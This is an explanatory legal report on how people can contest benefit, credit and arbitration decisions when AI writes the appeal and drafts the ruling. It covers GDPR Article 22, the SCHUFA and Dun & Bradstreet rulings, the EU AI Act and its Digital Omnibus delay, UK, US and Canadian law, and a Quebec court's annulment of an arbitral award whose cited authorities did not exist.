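# Contesting decisions when AI argues the case and AI decides it

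## Contesting a decision when AI writes both the case and the ruling

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and get it changed if it is wrong. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define it as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision" and note that the US Constitution often requires it when the government makes a decision about an individual. Most people encounter it in small matters, such as a parking fine, a refused insurance claim, a suspended account or a stopped benefit.

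People now use chatbots to write complaints and appeals, and complaints bodies report a rise in such letters. Agencies, insurers and platforms use AI to make decisions or draft replies, and one American arbitration body, the AAA-ICDR, offers an AI arbitrator. In this report, an advocate model is an AI system that writes a party's claim, defence, complaint or appeal, and an arbiter model is one that drafts or makes the ruling.

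The AI that argues the case and the AI that decides it are usually both large language models (LLMs). The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for judges in England and Wales, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), defines LLMs as models that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. To use an LLM as a judge, someone gives it the facts, each side's arguments and an instruction to decide, then takes the text it generates as the ruling or a draft of one. Suttle and Lillis (2026) test judge models in much this way in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*.

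### A £3,200 debt and three uses of AI

Suppose Joan Pritchard works part-time and receives a means-tested benefit. An automated system at the benefits agency compares her payments with payroll records, finds more earnings than she declared, and sends her a notice to repay £3,200. The records are wrong because her employer filed four months of wages twice, but Ms Pritchard does not know this. She pastes the notice into a chatbot, adds that she has always reported her wages honestly and cannot afford to pay, and posts the letter it writes. The letter is good, but it does not mention the duplicate wages because the chatbot never had the payroll data. Some weeks later, she receives a reply that an LLM drafted and an official approved. It responds courteously to both of her points and upholds the debt.

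If an official had read her letter and written the reply unaided, AI would have drafted only the submissions, and a person would have made the decision. Courts already handle such cases. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary accepts that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants get, and that few litigants can check what it gives them. Judges who suspect AI use should ask what checks the litigant made and explain that litigants are responsible for whatever they submit. The known dangers are hallucinated authority (a case, statute or quotation that an AI system invented) and prose that reads well but contains serious mistakes. A human decision-maker can still check the payroll file instead of relying on the letter.

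Her actual reply came from a different arrangement, in which AI drafts the ruling and a person signs it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) describes a pilot at the District Court of Rotterdam in which an LLM helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases. The paper finds that developers of AI for courts have worked far more on supporting judges than on replacing them. English judges are personally responsible for what is issued in their name and must read the underlying documents. But they have no general duty to describe their preparatory work, so a party may never learn that AI wrote the first draft.

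The value of the signature depends on what the signer did before signing. Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information and time to reach a different result. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, recommends looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An official who must approve ninety drafts in a morning has the authority but may have little of the time or information needed to reach a different result.

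The original debt notice is an example of AI deciding alone. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to solely automated decisions, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement. If the official signs every draft unread, Ms Pritchard's reply is also solely automated in practice. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, identifies as unsettled whether the right to human intervention covers only decisions that no human touched or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes.

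### What a challenge needs

To have a real chance, a person in Ms Pritchard's position needs notice of the decision, reasons for it, an opportunity to answer, a reviewer who can change the result, and a remedy.

Notice of a decision includes telling people how to object to it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how to, and others did not expect a response.

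Reasons matter because nobody can answer a case they have not seen. In *Doody*, a 1994 English case about prisoners, Lord Mustill said that fairness will very often require the authority to disclose at least the gist of what counts against a person. Ms Pritchard's notice gave only a total and a period. A list of the payroll entries would have shown her that the same wages appeared twice. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) calls contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor". *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (Wang, 2026) explains that Chinese law similarly requires an agency that refuses a licence in writing to give its reasons and tell the applicant about the right to seek administrative reconsideration or go to court.

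A person may get the chance to answer before a decision or after it, and the timing matters to someone living on benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), one of the cases Bellovin draws on in *Contestability*, the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their payments stop. The legal scholar Peter Cane, whom Suttle and Lillis quote, says the decision should rest solely on material that the parties have had a chance to see and answer. An arbiter model is hard to reconcile with this standard because its training data also shaped the ruling, and neither party has seen that data.

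The reviewer needs the power to change the result and must be open to persuasion. Suttle and Lillis describe a tension in this, because a judge who never changes their mind is a bad judge, but so is one who sides with the last argument or the cleverest advocate. To put things right for Ms Pritchard, the agency must cancel the debt, return any money it has already taken, and correct the payroll record so that the next comparison doesn't produce the same debt.

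In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron lists ten things that a government owes anyone it subjects to a penalty, stigma or serious loss. They include an impartial tribunal, an independent judicial officer with legal training, counsel, the right to confront witnesses, reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal. Ms Pritchard's exchange of letters gave her only three or four of the ten.

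### Reconsideration, appeal, judicial review and annulment

Her letter began an internal reconsideration, in which the organisation that made the decision looks at it again. This is quick and cheap, and it can correct a plain mistake of fact, but it may rely on the same records and software as the original decision.

An appeal goes to a separate body, usually a tribunal or a higher court, which can replace the decision with its own. In some appeals, called fresh or "de novo" reviews, the reviewer decides the whole case again. In narrower appeals, the reviewer looks only for an error in the first decision, often only an error of law.

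Judicial review is narrower still, because the court examines whether the authority acted within its powers, rationally and by a fair procedure, and generally does not reconsider the merits. If the claimant wins, the court usually cancels the decision and sends it back to the authority, which may then reach the same result lawfully. In England, subject to exceptions, the High Court must refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the fault.

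Annulment is a remedy in arbitration, where the parties have agreed to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. A court can cancel the award for a defect in the process, but it does not decide the dispute again, so an arbitrator's mistake about the facts will normally stand.

The labels have practical consequences. In *Daniel Brockie, R (on the application of) v The Parole Board* (2025), the High Court considered the case of a recalled prisoner who had been refused an oral hearing by the Parole Board. Under the Board's rules, one member first decides on the papers, and the prisoner can then ask a different member for a hearing. Judge Tindal held that this different member gives a second opinion and does not hear an appeal. The member must therefore judge independently whether fairness requires a hearing, and not simply check whether the first member went wrong. The judge relied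 on *Osborn* (2013), the leading UK Supreme Court case on the subject, in which Lord Reed objected that treating such a request as an appeal presumes the first decision to be correct, when the prisoner's complaint is that the Board reached it unfairly.

The same choice arises when an agency writes instructions for a drafting tool. If an LLM is given the debt notice and the complaint and asked to check whether the complaint reveals an error, it starts from the presumption Lord Reed criticised. Ms Pritchard's letter reveals no error, so the debt stands. If the LLM were asked to recalculate the debt from the underlying wage entries, it would at least have a chance of finding the duplicates, as would a human reviewer given the same task.

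### What contestation is for

The most obvious purpose of contesting a decision is to correct errors. The UK Supreme Court, in *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* (2014), repeated Lord Reed's view that a fair procedure tends to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives all the relevant information and someone tests it. Metikoš and Van Domselaar set out Richard Posner's economic version of this purpose, in which a legal system should minimise the combined cost of the harm from wrong decisions and the procedures themselves. On that view, a right of appeal is worth having only while the errors it prevents cost more than the appeals do. AI changes both costs, because it makes appeals cheaper to write and answer, and it can repeat a single mistake across thousands of cases.

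Lord Reed insisted that fair procedure matters for more than accuracy, because it also spares people the sense of injustice that comes from having no say. Waldron argues that applying a rule to a human being differs from deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because a human being has a point of view on the matter and can explain it. Metikoš and Van Domselaar cite a large body of psychological research, much of it by Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, which finds that people care about the fairness of a procedure independently of whether they win. One influential explanation is that they read their treatment as a sign of how far the authority values them as members of society.

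Contestation also holds power to account. One person's successful challenge can expose a fault that affects everyone in the same position, which Landau and colleagues count among the main benefits of contestation for government. Contestation develops the law too. Waldron observes that when parties argue over what a rule means, they invite the tribunal to read the law as a coherent whole, and a new reading sometimes wins. He admits that the more open the law is to argument, the harder it becomes to know in advance how it will apply.

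Kaminski and Urban draw on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, to argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States. Proposals there have leaned towards regulating systems as a whole, and they want the individual right as well. They classify possible designs by whether the law sets detailed rules or general standards for a challenge, and by whether it offers only a procedure or also substantive rights that a challenger can rely on. Ms Pritchard would do best with some substantive rights, because a procedure gets her a reply, but a rule that no one owes a debt calculated from duplicate records would get the debt cancelled.

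### How the purposes come apart

When people handle both sides of a dispute, they tend to achieve these purposes together. An official who listens to Ms Pritchard on the phone may ask for her payslips, notice the duplicates, cancel the debt and tell a colleague about the employer. When AI writes both sides, an agency can achieve one of these purposes without the others.

Suppose the agency adds a nightly check that finds duplicate wages and cancels the resulting debts before anyone writes in, so that it corrects these errors without giving anyone a hearing. A strict follower of Posner would be satisfied, and so, probably, would most of the people whose £3,200 debts were cancelled. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues against going further and giving up the hearing in exchange for such gains, because nobody should induce vulnerable people to surrender basic rights based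 on a projection that they will be better off. The nightly check is harmless on either view as long as people keep the right to a hearing for the mistakes it misses.

The reply Ms Pritchard actually received has the opposite defect: it answers her arguments but leaves the error in place. Metikoš and Van Domselaar show that theories of procedural justice differ on cases like this. If the point of reasons is to let a person take part in a rational argument, a plausible explanation may be enough, even if it does not reflect how the system worked. John Zerilli and colleagues defend this position by comparing AI systems with human judges. Nobody can inspect a judge's private motives either, and litigants contest the reasons the judge gives. Those who value contestation because it makes decisions more accurate reply that an unfaithful explanation leads people to contest the wrong thing and can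 give a faulty system legitimacy it has not earned.

The critics have the stronger argument in Ms Pritchard's case. A human judge's stated reasons may be incomplete, but they come from the person who made the decision. The LLM that drafted her reply only justified a debt figure that came from other software, and she could dispute that justification for months without getting any closer to the payroll file.

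It is harder to say whether anyone heard her. A chatbot wrote her letter, but people have always had lawyers write for them, and Waldron's list includes a right to counsel. A competent lawyer would have asked to see her payslips before writing. A chatbot could do the same, and whether it does probably matters more than who wrote the sentences. The agency's official approved a text about her but may not have read what she sent.

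Automating both sides also weakens accountability and hinders the development of the law, though less visibly. An agency can answer ten thousand AI-written letters with AI-drafted replies without any official noticing that four hundred of the letters concern the same employer. A new legal argument can go unnoticed in the same way, and it changes the law only if it reaches someone with the authority to adopt it. Almada proposes making contestability a requirement at every stage of a system's life, from design onwards, instead of adding a human at the end. This is partly because affected people may lack the information they need to use their right to human intervention, and the human who intervenes may introduce biases.

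## Rights to human review and explanation in law

Whether Ms Pritchard can insist on a human reviewer under European law depends largely on whether the agency's staff, particularly the official who signed, took a real part in the decision. The GDPR gives its strongest rights only to people who face a solely automated decision. If an official took a real part in her case, those rights don't apply, and she has to rely on ordinary benefits law and more general rights to information.

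### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A demand for £3,200 clearly has a legal effect. For the vaguer category of similar effects, recital 71 offers two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. (Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rights on their own.)

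The Court of Justice of the European Union reads Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, as a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore breach it even if nobody complains, although the wording suggests that a person has to object first.

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three situations. The first is when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, as an insurer might argue about an automated quote. The second is when EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally use this exception. The third is when the person gives explicit consent. Public authorities can seldom rely on consent, because recital 43 treats it as doubtful where there is a clear imbalance of power, and someone who needs a benefit to pay rent cannot realistically refuse.

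Where an organisation relies on contract or consent to make an automated decision, Article 22(3) requires it to provide at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that statute, but the Court has since held that they must include the same three rights. Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, to cases of explicit consent or substantial public interest. This restriction matters for disability benefits because nearly every appeal includes a doctor's letter.

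Article 22 of the GDPR sets no standard of review, so the person who intervenes might recalculate a disputed debt in full or just look for an obvious mistake. The GDPR's general rules give the organisation one month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two more. The right to an explanation of the individual decision appears in recital 71 but not in Article 22, and lawyers argued for years about whether it existed.

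### SCHUFA and the decision made upstream

The Court's first major ruling on Article 22 came in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a person the judgment calls OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA, and OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and an outline of how such scores work, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

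If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because the lender that made the decision did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have made a decision. The Court prevented this by interpreting "decision" broadly. It held that producing an automated score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The referring court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

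The ruling partly answers Almada's question about decisions that automated processing effectively shapes. Article 22 can still apply when a human is involved at the end of the process. But the case concerned two separate organisations, and the Court gave no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the content of an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to know when automated decision-making is used on them and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least where the decision falls under Article 22. The Court interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK's finances as inadequate. CK won an order for an explanation but had to return to court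 because Dun & Bradstreet supplied almost nothing more.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result, in a form that an ordinary person can follow. CK must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Handing over a formula or an algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every computational step. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

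A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. Someone independent therefore examines the material even if the person never sees it. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a business secret, and the Court found that such a rule is not allowed.

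The Court tied the explanation to a practical end, the right to contest under Article 22(3). A plausible but unfaithful explanation, one that does not describe the procedure "actually applied", would fall short of the ruling, so the Court's position is close to that of the critics of such explanations.

### An AI draft with a human signature

Ms Pritchard's reply raises the issue in a form that neither ruling dealt with, because the same agency uses the LLM and employs the official. The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than a token gesture.

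In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their part was much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. So a company that wants to rely on its reviewers needs evidence of what they did.

SCHUFA adds an argument about reliance. If officials approve almost every draft, the draft looks like the decision and the signature like a formality. The approval rate cannot settle the matter, though. Suppose that 95 of every 100 drafts are right. A careful official who catches all the bad ones will approve 95, and one who reads nothing will approve 100. The two rates are close together, and a careful official with a very good drafting tool might approve 99. A court would learn more from whether the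 official opened the payroll file, how long they spent on it, and what happened to drafts that later turned out to be wrong. (Experiments on human reviewers bear on how often people catch such errors.)

Ms Pritchard could also challenge the £3,200 figure, which would be a stronger argument than challenging the letter. The matching software produced the figure, and both the LLM and the official took it as given. That is much closer to what happened in SCHUFA, where a figure calculated earlier in the process determined what the people who received it did. She could concede that the official read every word of the draft and still argue that nobody reviewed the figure.

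The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is easy to apply to the matching software. The agency can list the payroll entries, show how it added them up and say that, without the second set of entries for those four months, there would have been no debt. Applying the ruling to the LLM is harder. The agency can disclose the instructions and documents it gave the model. It can also change one fact and rerun the case, several times if necessary, since the model can give different answers to the same question. But it cannot safely present the reasons in the draft as an account of how the model reached its conclusion, because those reasons may be unfaithful.

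These rights depend on the decision being solely automated. If an official reads the file properly for twenty minutes but still misses the duplicates, that review may be enough to take the case outside Article 22. Ms Pritchard would then have no right under the article to another human review, and a much weaker claim to an explanation of the software.

### What Article 22 leaves out

The right in Article 22 of the GDPR belongs only to natural persons. A baker who trades under her own name has a claim if she loses her account on a delivery platform, but a bakery that is a limited company does not. The Digital Services Act's complaint rules for online platforms protect companies in some of these cases.

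Article 22 requires human intervention on "the part of the controller", the organisation that decides how to use the data. This does not have to be an independent appeal. The reviewer can be a colleague of whoever set up the system, with the same manager and the same records. Article 22 does not require a different person to take the second look, though even the Parole Board's rules in *Brockie* required a different member.

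The drafters also assumed that a human would make the challenge, and the article does not address complaints written by a chatbot. The right to express "his or her point of view" presumably covers a letter that an advocate model wrote and the person adopted, as it would cover a lawyer's letter. But the organisation has no duty to find out whether the letter left out something its sender would have wanted to say. The article also does not stop the human reviewer from reading only an LLM's summary of the complaint, or from asking the same LLM what to do about it. An exchange could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 22(3) even if the one person on each side had read little of what the other's software wrote.

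### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 focuses on AI systems rather than individual decisions, imposing duties on those who build and use "high-risk" AI. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a set of facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61 limits the dispute-resolution part to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and adds that final decision-making in the courts must remain human. Another entry covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, as in Ms Pritchard's debt notice.

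The list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the handling of an ordinary claim for a damaged car. It covers an arbiter model used by a court, but not an advocate model used by a litigant. Article 6(3) also lets a provider argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves something a human has already completed. A court that used an LLM to tidy the prose of a judgment might succeed with that argument. An agency whose LLM also drafts the outcome should find it harder. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people.

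Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, except one used in critical infrastructure. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

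Article 86 of the AI Act does not contain the word "solely", so an official's careful reading of an AI-drafted ruling does not defeat the right to an explanation, though it might defeat a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 may therefore become the more useful provision for such rulings. However, it gives no right to a human reviewer or to contest the result, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent explanation. Other articles of the Act require organisations to assign competent people with real authority to oversee high-risk systems, and to tell individuals when such a system makes or assists decisions about them.

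Most of this has yet to take effect. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The Council and Parliament each settled a negotiating position in March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and they reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament's two responsible committees backed the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

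The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including courts and benefits. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, whose duties the amendment postponed, and it began to apply in August 2026 on the Act's original timetable. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies them is in the high-risk chapter. An agency could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, but a claimant could answer that Annex III already lists the system by name. Both readings are plausible, so a person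 who needs an explanation in 2026 would do better to ask under the GDPR as well.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The same November 2025 package contained a proposal to amend the GDPR, and the two proposals have since progressed at very different speeds. The GDPR proposal would have replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with a statement that solely automated decisions are allowed if one of the specified conditions is met. It would have kept the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

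EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from a European network of digital rights groups, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions". The conditions would have stayed much the same, so that change alone might have altered little in court, although it would have weakened the signal that automation is the exception. The new test for contracts mattered more. At present an organisation has trouble calling automation "necessary" if a person could reasonably do the job. Under the Commission's recital 38, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the fact that a human could also take the decision would not prevent the organisation from automating it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the organisation would only have to choose the least intrusive.

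EDRi predicted that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. This seems fair for credit and other contracts, because almost any routine decision about a customer could pass the new test. Ms Pritchard's agency would have gained little, because it relies on legislation, not a contract.

The member states seem to have disliked the proposed redesign of Article 22. A first compromise text appeared in the Council in February 2026, and in March EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) listed the redesign among the amendments that appeared to be gone. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* said it was "no longer present". By 22 June the Presidency had produced five compromise texts, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The ambassadors' guidance that month covered trade secrets,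 cookie consent and the reporting of cyber incidents, which suggests that governments were no longer in serious dispute over Article 22.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* summarised the main GDPR changes for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The changes concern pseudonymised data, biometric checks and AI training, and Article 22 is not among them. Because a news summary can leave things out, this only mildly supports the view that the February deletion survived.

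Parliament has no position yet. Lawmakers presented a first draft report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), which leaned towards stronger privacy protection (MLex, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*). Members then tabled more than a thousand amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, which the campaign group noyb analysed in *Ranking*. On 7 December the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks had paused because of a split inside the EPP, Parliament's largest group. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament has a position, and the national leaders' target of agreeing everything by the end of 2026 now looks unrealistic. As of December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording, and the Commission's version could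 return only through Parliament or the final negotiations.

A less noticed part of the proposal, on access to personal data, could matter more to people in Ms Pritchard's position. Under current law, people don't have to give a reason when they request their own data. In case C-307/22, decided in 2023, the Court of Justice held that a patient could have a free copy of dental records even if the patient wanted them in order to sue the dentist. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for requests when people "abuse" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Fighting a benefit debt might easily count as such an abuse.

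The Council's February draft narrowed this to cases in which the organisation can demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples is a person who submits excessive numbers of "identical or largely similar requests" with the sole aim of causing harm. Chatbots routinely produce largely similar requests for many people who intend no harm. An agency that received four hundred near-identical letters about one employer would need to keep in mind that each came from a different person.

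### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed it in much the same direction as the Commission proposed, but has gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026.

Article 22A uses the same test of meaningful human involvement, and requires anyone applying it to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22B still prohibits solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions. Solely automated decisions that use other data no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions, though the organisation still needs a lawful basis for using the data. Whenever a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it and enable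 them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

On paper, the person affected loses the general prohibition but keeps the remedies. The text improves in one respect, because the article itself now lists information about the decision as an express safeguard. But people who never complain lose a real protection, because organisations had to obey the prohibition without being asked.

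Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The regulations could require a reviewer to examine the underlying records, which would help a great deal with AI-drafted rulings, or they could accept a brief check of the draft. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but are not bound by them, because both came after Brexit.

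### The United States and Canada

The American guarantee of due process binds public bodies but, with few exceptions, not private insurers or platforms. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it protects companies as well as individuals. It applies whether a human or a machine made the decision.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case on welfare payments, the Supreme Court set out what a hearing must offer. Recipients must have adequate notice of the reasons, the chance to confront adverse witnesses and present their case orally, and a decision based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing. The Court found an exchange of letters inadequate because it thought most recipients could not write effectively or get professional help. Writing also prevents people from adapting their argument to what the decision-maker seems to think important.

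Chatbots weaken the first of those reasons considerably. The second still holds, because an official can misunderstand even a well-written letter, and the claimant isn't there to notice. If Ms Pritchard had been in a room with someone who kept referring to her undeclared wages in March, she would probably have said that she had only one job in March. The Court also held that the person deciding should not have taken part in the decision under review. American judges would have to work out what that means when the same model helps with both the original decision and the review. *Goldberg* gives them little guidance, because the Court was considering only human officials.

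Six years later the Court became more cautious. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court found that the written procedure, with a full hearing afterwards, was enough. American courts still use the balancing test it set out. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong result under the existing procedure together with the probable value of any additional safeguard, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure.

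The test suits AI in some ways, because testing a system on many cases can reveal how often it is wrong. But the Court also said that the risk of error should be judged across the generality of cases, not by rare exceptions. AI makes this weakness worse, because a matching system that is right 99 per cent of the time looks safe on that measure even if all its errors fall on the staff of a few employers who filed their payroll twice. The error rate itself is also open to argument. In *Mathews*, the reversal rate ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which cases were counted.

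Canada's federal government took a more administrative route with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019. The directive covers technology that "assists or replaces" a human decision-maker's judgment, so an LLM that drafts replies for officials to sign can fall within it. Departments must first complete an impact assessment, which places a system at one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. A machine may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also give notice, explain how and why they reached a decision, and tell people how to challenge it.

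This avoids the European difficulty with the word "solely", and it fits Ms Pritchard's reply better than Article 22 does. But the directive is a Treasury Board instruction to federal departments. It does not apply to provinces, courts or companies, and a breach does not in itself give anyone a right to sue. A Canadian in her position would rely on the recourse already in the benefits legislation, or on judicial review.

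### Ms Pritchard's case in EU and UK law

Suppose first that her agency is in an EU country. The debt notice was solely automated and had a legal effect, so it was unlawful unless national legislation authorised it and provided safeguards, including human intervention. The reply is harder to classify because Ms Pritchard cannot know what the official did before signing it. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complied, so the agency should have to produce the evidence. Article 22 gives her no second review of the reply if the agency shows that an official examined the case properly, but if it cannot show this, she never received the promised human intervention.

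In the UK, the notice would be lawful from the start as long as it used no sensitive data and the agency had the Article 22C safeguards in place. British social security law has in any case allowed computers to make benefit decisions since 1998, provided an official is responsible for the computer. She could not rely on the AI Act, but her dispute about the reply would depend on much the same facts as in the EU. The legal test would be whether there was meaningful human involvement.

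In the UK, she has a better route through the First-tier Tribunal. After asking the agency to reconsider, she can normally appeal within a month against the entitlement decision that created the debt. The tribunal reviews the case afresh and can ask for payslips. It does not matter there whether a human, a computer or both made the original mistake. Most EU countries have some equivalent, though the body and the time limits vary.

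To win, she still has to discover the duplicates, and the most useful right for that is in Article 15 of the GDPR. In both the EU and the UK, she can ask for a copy of the personal data the agency holds about her, including the payroll entries, without having to prove that the decision was automated. The copy would show the same four months of wages twice, which she could find by reading it or by pasting it into the chatbot that wrote her first letter. Article 16 then entitles her to have the record corrected. She should send the correction request both to the agency and to the tax authority or whoever else supplied the payroll data, because Article 19 requires an organisation that corrects a record to tell those it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

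## Court rulings on decisions written with AI

Ms Pritchard can take her case to a tribunal for a fresh review, whether a person or an AI wrote the agency's reply. Someone who loses in arbitration has no such appeal, and their best remaining argument may be that the arbitrator did not really make the decision. Since 2025, losing parties in Canada, South Africa, India and the United States have gone to court over rulings they believed AI had helped to write.

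### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

On 22 April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the legal authorities central to its reasoning did not exist. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the judgment as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

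Centre de Santé Osman, which provides accommodation and care for adults, claimed about CAD 1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for almost three years in which it said it had beds available but no residents. Osman's agreement with the authority required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but ARIHQ, the association that represents Osman, did not send the notice until August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

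In Quebec, annulment is the only way to challenge an arbitration award. A court can annul an award only on a few listed grounds, even if the award is surprising or legally doubtful. Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, because the Civil Code forbids people from agreeing on their own limitation periods. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument, partly because an error of law is not a ground for annulment. They also argued that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, because AI had apparently drafted the award.

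The evidence of AI use was in the footnotes to the arbitrator's own reasoning, which cited an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The article could not be found, the reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the earlier award did not exist. The health authority objected that no expert had shown that AI was involved. According to the translated extracts on Barry Sookman's blog, the judge answered that proof on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, was enough. Since every source supporting the reasoning was false, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

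The legal ground was the breach of the agreed procedure. The parties had to pick their arbitrator from a list of ten, and people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. Justice Sheehan supported this rule against delegation with the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret and the maxim "he who decides must hear". He also quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that judges often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. This is a strong argument against AI drafting in particular, because arbitrators who choose the outcome and have an LLM write the reasons have decided personally but skipped the step that tends to expose mistakes.

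Jeanniot gave a different account to the journal *Global Arbitration Review*, which Mayer Brown quotes. He said he reached and wrote the decision himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and trusted it without checking them. If so, AI did not decide the case, and the finding of delegation is mistaken. The fake footnotes show that he did not check the citations, but they are consistent with either account of who decided the case.

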